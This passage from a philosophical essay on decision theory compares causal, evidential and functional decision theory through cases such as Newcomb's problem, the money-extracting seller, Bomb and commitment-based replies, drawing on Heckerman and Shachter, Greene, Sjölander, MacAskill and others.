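They were dissatisfied with theories that take interventions as basic. Suppose we want to know whether considering himself wealthy would make a man happy, so we give him a large sum of stolen money and tell him it is stolen. The gift is an intervention on his wealth if he doesn't care how he becomes rich, but not if he does, because then it affects his happiness directly as well as through his wealth. We therefore have to know what causes his happiness before we can say whether we have intervened. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, later made the same point with a horror story in which a man wishes on a monkey's paw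 for wealth and receives it through the death of his son.

Heckerman and Shachter start instead with what a person can choose. A variable is *unresponsive* to her decisions if, in every state of the world she thinks possible, it would have the same value whatever she chose. A group of variables are the causes of another variable, relative to her decisions, if her decisions can't change that variable without changing at least one in the group, and the same isn't true of any smaller group taken from it.

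On this definition, the same two variables can be cause and effect for one decision and not for another. Someone might believe that a person's sex causes breast cancer relative to microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception, but not relative to an operation at birth. The direction of causation can also reverse. If an experimenter places weights on the movable lid of a cylinder of gas, she sets the pressure, and pressure is a cause of volume. She could instead fix the lid in place, which sets the volume and makes volume a cause of pressure, but she can't do both at once.

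To apply the definition to Newcomb's problem, an agent has to say which states of the world are possible, where a state specifies what would happen under each choice. There are four:

- Box B is full whatever she does.
- Box B is empty whatever she does.
- Box B is full only if she takes one box.
- Box B is full only if she takes both.

A causal theorist thinks that only the first two are possible, so the contents of the box are unresponsive to her decision. An FDT agent thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the box is full only if she takes one box, so for her the contents respond to her decision, which is a cause of them. Heckerman and Shachter assume that people can easily tell whether something responds to a decision. That is reasonable when the question is whether quitting smoking would change someone's health, but in Newcomb's problem the two sides disagree about whether the contents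 respond.

The definition helps with ordinary causal claims because it requires people to say what change they have in mind. But an agent can't use it to work out which variable to set. If causes depend on decisions, she must identify her decision before she can draw the causal graph, so she can't use the graph to find out what her decision is. The definition also doesn't exclude any of the four candidates. Heckerman and Shachter allow decisions that nobody could carry out, such as an imaginary therapy that alters a patient's genes.

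Shachter and Heckerman's later work on the value of control suggests that the formalism gives little reason to favour acts over policies. They imagine paying a wizard to change a variable, and distinguish fixing its value from fixing how it responds to its causes. Suppose a firm sees a sales forecast before it orders stock. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" is worth nothing, because the forecast would no longer carry any information about real demand. Making the forecast track demand more closely is worth a good deal. Fixing a value resembles setting an act, and fixing a response resembles setting a policy. Shachter and Heckerman can put a price on either intervention, but the firm has to find out for itself which one is available.

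### Choosing variables and finding agents

Woodward has also proposed criteria for choosing variables, three of which bear on decisions. A variable should be a well-defined target for intervention. Setting it to a given value should have the same effects however one does so. And one should be able to set each variable in a model to any of its values, whatever values the others have.

The output fails the requirement of a well-defined target until someone explains what it means to set it. Policies and physical states fail the requirement of uniform effects when the predictor responds to details they leave out. The requirement of independent settings rules out a model that contains both a policy and the exact physical state that realises it, but allows either one alone. Acts meet all three requirements in the usual test problems.

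This is weak support for causal decision theory, because Woodward's criteria determine which variables may appear in a graph, and a graph can contain several acceptable variables. In the transparent-box problem, with a predictor who responds to the agent's whole policy, both the policy and the act are acceptable. A modeller can calculate the effects of setting either one, and the criteria don't settle which calculation the agent should act on.

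Another approach is to identify agents by experiment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe that modellers often just assume which parts of a system are agents. They propose that an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently, and they use this definition to derive an algorithm for discovering agents from data.

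In the garden, a timer that switches on the sprinkler would keep to its schedule even if the pipes were empty. A gardener who wanted wet soil would notice and use a watering can, because her rule for acting, unlike the timer's, depends on what her acts achieve. A mechanised graph shows this dependence as an arrow into her decision rule from the mechanisms that determine the results of her acts.

The proposal gives a principled reason to exclude some variables that meet the definition of an intervention. Random fluctuations in a muscle can move a hand, but they wouldn't change if the movement had different results. The same is true of the dot on a person's forehead and, within one lifetime, of her genes. Excluding these variables leaves the process that selects the act.

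But the test doesn't show which part of that process the agent should set. Suppose a researcher replaces Newcomb's predictor with someone who tosses a coin, and tells the participants. An agent that sets its act still takes both boxes, while an agent that sets its policy switches from one box to both. If the researcher instead fines participants $2,000 for taking the transparent box, neither agent takes it. Each adapts to what it believes its choice influences, so each counts as an agent. The experiments would reveal only which variable each one treats as its choice.

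## Whether success fixes the variable

Experiments could show which agents end up with the most money, though they may not show which variable an agent ought to set. In Newcomb's problem, against a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers win $11,000. "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" is the one-boxers' standard taunt to causal decision theorists.

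### Choosing what the test varies

The taunt rests on a serious argument. Decision theory is about choosing effective means to one's ends, so it seems to count against a theory if its followers can expect to achieve their ends less well than the followers of another. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, builds a method on this argument, in which decision theorists should test theories much as pharmacologists test drugs and look for principles only after seeing the results.

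Greene follows the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms must each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Under standard game theory, they should pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling thought the best rule anyone could find for such a game was rational, whatever its justification.

Greene doesn't think the taunt establishes EDT, because EDT's success doesn't carry over to other problems. When the boxes are transparent, evidential agents take both and end up as poor as causal agents. The test itself also poses a difficulty, because someone testing decisions has to choose what to vary, just as a pharmacologist has to choose what to vary between patients.

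Greene illustrates this with James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse. If a tester varies the *act* and controls for what is already in the account, everyone who accepts ends up $1,000 richer than if they had refused. If the tester varies the *decision theory* and lets the psychologist examine each kind of agent, those whose theory advises refusing usually get the million. Greene attributes the whole dispute over Newcomb's problem to this choice of independent variable.

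Causal theorists in effect answer the taunt by insisting on the test that varies acts. One-boxers are richer because they usually face a full box, while two-boxers usually face an empty one. Among people who face the same kind of box, those who take both always leave $1,000 richer. Joyce holds that a causal agent makes the best of whichever situation she is in.

### Fair problems

Causal theorists also say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet and would do very well if a predictor made exactly its followers rich. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent will do, however she arrives at the decision, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one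 box.

Yudkowsky and Soares require that in a *fair* problem the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in the dilemma at hand (quoted in Schwarz, *On Functional Decision Theory*). They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. As MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, they also admit in a footnote that they can't yet define this class of problems.

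The requirement does exclude some easy counterexamples. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), imagines a government that tortures people who believe in FDT. Believers would do badly only because the government punishes them for their theory. In a second example, which is harder to dismiss, a predictor gives people a box with a million dollars in it if they *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and an empty box otherwise. This rewards behaviour, and two-boxers get rich. The words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude this example because the behaviour belongs to a different dilemma, but defenders of FDT then need to explain why only behaviour in the present dilemma should count.

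Schwarz objects that the definition of a fair problem uses the word "depend". A causal theorist will say that the outcome in Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is in box B, which is outside the agent's control, so the problem is unfair. An evidential theorist can read "depend" as correlation, and will find that EDT often does better than FDT. The definition favours FDT only if the contents of the box depend on the agent's behaviour in FDT's sense. One therefore has to decide what varies with the choice before deciding which problems are fair.

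### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander complains that philosophers often say one decision theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes to define a theory's performance as the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made a whole population follow it, perhaps through education.

In his model of Newcomb's problem, an agent's theory influences her act and may also influence the prediction, for instance through her eye movements or neural activity. With the usual prizes, the score of a theory *d* is:

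$1,000 × P(takes both | do(theory = *d*)) + $1,000,000 × P(predicted to take one | do(theory = *d*))

Everyone takes both boxes under CDT and, if the predictor is accurate enough, only the opaque box under EDT. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Compared with EDT, CDT gains $1,000 from the transparent box and loses an expected $1,000,000 × Δ from the opaque one. It beats EDT only if Δ is less than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

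If the predictor expects two-boxing from 99 per cent of causal agents and 1 per cent of evidential agents, Δ is 0.98 and EDT wins by $979,000. If she looks only at people's age, sex and schooling, and the policy changes none of these, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. Her record before the policy-maker intervenes could be excellent in both cases, but the result depends on whether her predictions would change with the policy.

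This definition is clear and useful, but the score results from an intervention that sets the agent's theory. Sjölander's appendix shows that setting the act in the same model leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes gains $1,000 however accurate the predictor is. Timing also matters, because a policy-maker who changed people's theory after the prediction was made couldn't affect the prediction, and Δ would be zero.

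| What the tester sets | Does the prediction change? | Which does better |
|---|---|---|
| The theory, before a prediction that responds to it | Yes | One-boxing, by $979,000 |
| The theory, after the prediction | No | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| The act | No | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |

Sjölander rejects scores that set the act because they compare acts rather than the theories that produce them. That is a good reason for a policy-maker deciding what schools should teach. But an agent facing the boxes isn't making that decision, and a causal theorist can deny that the policy-maker's question is hers.

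The answers to the two questions differ most for a theory of Sjölander's own, *personal decision theory*, in which each agent maximises her estimate of what she would receive instead of an average for the population. Suppose 60 per cent of people would be better off smoking and 40 per cent would be better off abstaining. Under CDT, as Sjölander defines it, everyone smokes. Under personal decision theory, each person chooses correctly if she knows how each act would turn out for her. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent knows exactly what both options would pay and takes the larger amount. Yet personal decision theory gets the same low score as CDT when the predictor responds to theories.

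Even if we accept the policy-maker's point of view, the score does not determine which variable an agent should set. Under Sjölander's assumptions, theories that recommend the same acts get the same score, whichever variable they use to reach them. The best theory recommends smoking in the smoking problem, because imposing EDT would deprive everyone of smoking, worth $1,000 each, without removing any lesions. It also recommends taking one box against a predictor who responds to theories. FDT and Spohn's theory, in which the agent sets her physical decision, both recommend these acts, so they get the same score.

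Sjölander notes that a theory that randomises could score better than one that always gives the same advice. If the predictor forecasts whichever choice is more likely, agents who took both boxes 49 per cent of the time would always find the million and average $1,000,490.

### One agent or everyone who shares her theory

The twin prisoner's dilemma would distinguish FDT from Spohn's theory, but Sjölander leaves problems with several interacting agents to future work. Extending his score to this case would require deciding whether the policy-maker imposes a theory on one twin or both. A theory that recommends cooperating scores higher than one that recommends defecting if she imposes it on both twins, but lower if she imposes it on only one.

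In Schwarz's example *Procreation*, this choice counts against FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same decision and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children, and his life is much worse than that of someone in his position who follows causal decision theory.

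Causal agents do better if we compare sons who already exist, but if we imagine giving one theory to the whole family, a family of causal agents dies out in the first generation. Both are comparisons of success, and Schwarz will prefer the one between existing sons, while a defender of FDT will prefer the one between families.

Schwarz also doubts that success in dilemmas like the twins' is a reason to change theories, because one could change what agents care about instead. Suppose each twin values the other's money as much as her own. Their total is $2,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,001,000 if only one does, and $2,000 if neither does. Cooperating raises the total whatever the other twin does, so causal agents cooperate. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would give a causal agent some concern for others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he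 thinks such problems practically never arise.

### Paying for an expected loss

The reply that one-boxers had better opportunities doesn't work if a causal agent loses money she could have kept by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed such a case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. The seller's predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and both know this.

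Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains money only 25 per cent of the time. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar and loses 25 cents, so an evidential agent buys nothing.

A causal agent treats yesterday's prediction as fixed. The seller can't have predicted that the agent would buy both boxes, so at least one must contain $3. The agent's probabilities that each box contains money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box must have a probability of 1/2 or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it, but after paying he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

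Oesterheld and Conitzer then make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that he can pay 20 cents to cancel the offer. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

The seller only has to predict the buyer better than chance, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills. The buyer then values at least one box at 5 cents or more above its price, but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are about this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where Oesterheld and Conitzer report that an online program had won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. Tossing a coin would protect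 the buyer, but ordinary CDT never requires him to toss one, and the seller could empty the boxes if she saw him do it.

A test that sets the act would still support buying. Suppose the seller has predicted that the buyer will buy one of the boxes, and a researcher then tosses a coin to decide which box he gets. Half the time he gets the full one, so he gains 50 cents on average. This result is correct but doesn't help him, because he will actually choose the box himself, in the way the seller has learned to predict. The case is better evidence against setting the act than one-boxers' greater wealth is, because the buyer could foresee his loss and avoid it by not buying.

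But it doesn't identify a replacement, because agents who condition on their act, set their decision or set their output can all avoid the loss. An FDT agent might still incur the loss if the seller relied on statistics about similar people instead of a model of the agent's reasoning. On the reading of FDT that MacAskill finds most natural, the agent would then hold the prediction fixed and buy a box.

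### A theory that advises replacing itself

A causal agent who expected to meet such sellers would want to stop being one. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about binding commitments, and people on LessWrong have generalised it into an argument that agents who follow other theories would rewrite themselves to follow FDT. CDT therefore seems to fail by its own standard.

But rewriting oneself is an act, so a CDT agent evaluates it by its effects, and it can affect only later predictions. If she rewrites herself on Tuesday, she will want her new self to take one box if the predictor examines her on Wednesday, but both boxes if the predictor examined her on Monday. An FDT agent would take one box in both cases if each predictor had modelled her procedure. A CDT agent would therefore adopt a hybrid, whose choices depend on whether the predictor examined her before or after the rewriting,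 rather than FDT.

The seller's offer shows how much the date matters. Before Sunday, a causal buyer who couldn't randomise would make himself refuse both boxes. Suppose he could instead bind himself on Monday, after the prediction. He would reason that binding himself to buy the more promising box was worth at least 50 cents, and would commit himself to the very mistake he needed to avoid. (Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that he can't commit himself on Monday.)

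CDT can recommend its own replacement, but this is not a defect peculiar to CDT. MacAskill points out that FDT would be a bad theory to have in a world that burned FDT agents at the stake. In his parallel from ethics, someone who learns that utilitarianism is true might start treating people as mere means and end up doing less good, which wouldn't make utilitarianism false. The rewriting argument shows that having a theory can have effects of its own. A causal agent discovers these effects by evaluating acts, so they give her no reason to evaluate anything else.

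### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is *Bomb*, a case in which FDT's followers seem to do catastrophically badly. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

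FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's procedure had returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty, and she would have saved $100. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most utility.

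Before the prediction, though, taking Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion, because it saves $100 at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death. Nearly all agents with this policy would keep their money, but every agent who sees the bomb and takes Left burns to death.

Abram Demski defends the first way of counting in his reply to MacAskill. He holds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a policy by its expected utility over that whole process, using the probabilities from before the agent observes anything. MacAskill had objected that this standard gives silly advice to someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches and has since learned that she prefers hummus, because her old probabilities favour avocado. Demski answers this well by pointing out that the policy of choosing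 whichever sandwich she turns out to like does better, by her old probabilities, than always choosing avocado.

The answer doesn't help with *Bomb*, where the best policy does require the agent to burn. Schwarz suggests a test that gives the opposite result, comparing how well theories do across many different problems regardless of how agents got into them. He thinks selfish causal agents usually beat equally selfish FDT agents on this test, but admits he can't prove that it is the more adequate one.

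Many readers find *Bomb* decisive because they are surer that the agent should pay $100 than they are of any theory. *How to not do decision theory backwards* objects to this way of arguing, which justifies a claim about how to choose by starting from a verdict about what to choose. The same objection would apply to those who start from the conviction that one should leave Newcomb's problem rich.

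### Judging acts or designing agents

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. A *criterion of rightness* is like the definition of checkmate, which determines who has won a game of chess. A *decision procedure* is like the rules of thumb a player needs, such as not bringing her queen out early, because she would play badly if she thought only about that definition. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. He thinks FDT mostly looks like an attempt to find the best procedure and then judge acts by whether they conform to it.

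Yudkowsky and Soares encourage this reading when they say it would be great news that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and ask whether parents should hide decision theory textbooks from their children. MacAskill replies that the best theory for a child depends on the predictors and genes she will encounter. He adds that nobody should use any of these theories all the time, because the calculations take too long.

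Bentham's Bulldog draws a sharper line in his 2026 essay, arguing that decision theory is about which acts are rational, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. He adds that each theory gets the most utility by its own measure, so utility can't settle which is right. He also says that evidential agents will be healthier on average in the smoking problem because fewer of them smoke. That would be true only if the lesion influenced which theory people followed. In Sjölander's model it doesn't, so evidential agents are as likely to have the lesion as everyone else.

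A reply from July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, accepts the division of labour. It leaves the word "rational" to academic decision theorists and presents FDT's updateless advice as a study of commitment. Everyone agrees that it is good to commit in advance to resisting a blackmailer who can predict one's response. The essay therefore proposes a single "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who has made this commitment and then faces *Bomb* takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, knowing that the choice is irrational.

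The essay calls the commitment tautologically beneficial, but the commitment helps only with predictions made after it. A note in the essay argues that earlier predictions don't matter because nobody has been predicting human beings closely enough. The appeal to loyalty also changes the agent's preferences. The character in the essay's version of *Bomb* takes Left partly because she would hate herself for breaking faith. If hating herself would be worse for her than burning, a causal agent with her preferences would take Left too. If it wouldn't, she still needs a reason to keep the commitment now that the bomb is in front of her.

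### Separate verdicts on acts and dispositions

MacAskill's own proposal, *global expected utility theory*, applies to everything that can be assessed. The right act is the one that maximises expected utility, and the same test applies separately to dispositions, sets of rules and decision procedures. He favours a causal version, which allows him to say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, if other people can tell what sort of person one is.

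This pluralism fits the results of the tests. A policy-maker choosing a curriculum and a programmer building an agent can both use a score that treats the decision theory as the variable being set, while someone judging a single purchase can ask what the act caused. All three can agree on every number, and none has to say that the others are wrong about rationality.

The pluralist tells an agent who sees two full boxes that taking both is the right act and that being disposed to leave the $1,000 is the right disposition. She can't act on both verdicts, because she can't both take the $1,000 and leave it. MacAskill says that an act can be irrational even though it comes from the rational disposition to have. That describes an agent who leaves the $1,000, but it doesn't settle whether she should. She should follow CDT if the verdict on acts should guide her, and do what FDT recommends if the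 verdict on dispositions should guide her.

The two verdicts give her the same guidance only while she can still influence the prediction. During that time, acquiring the better disposition is one of her available acts, and CDT already recommends it.
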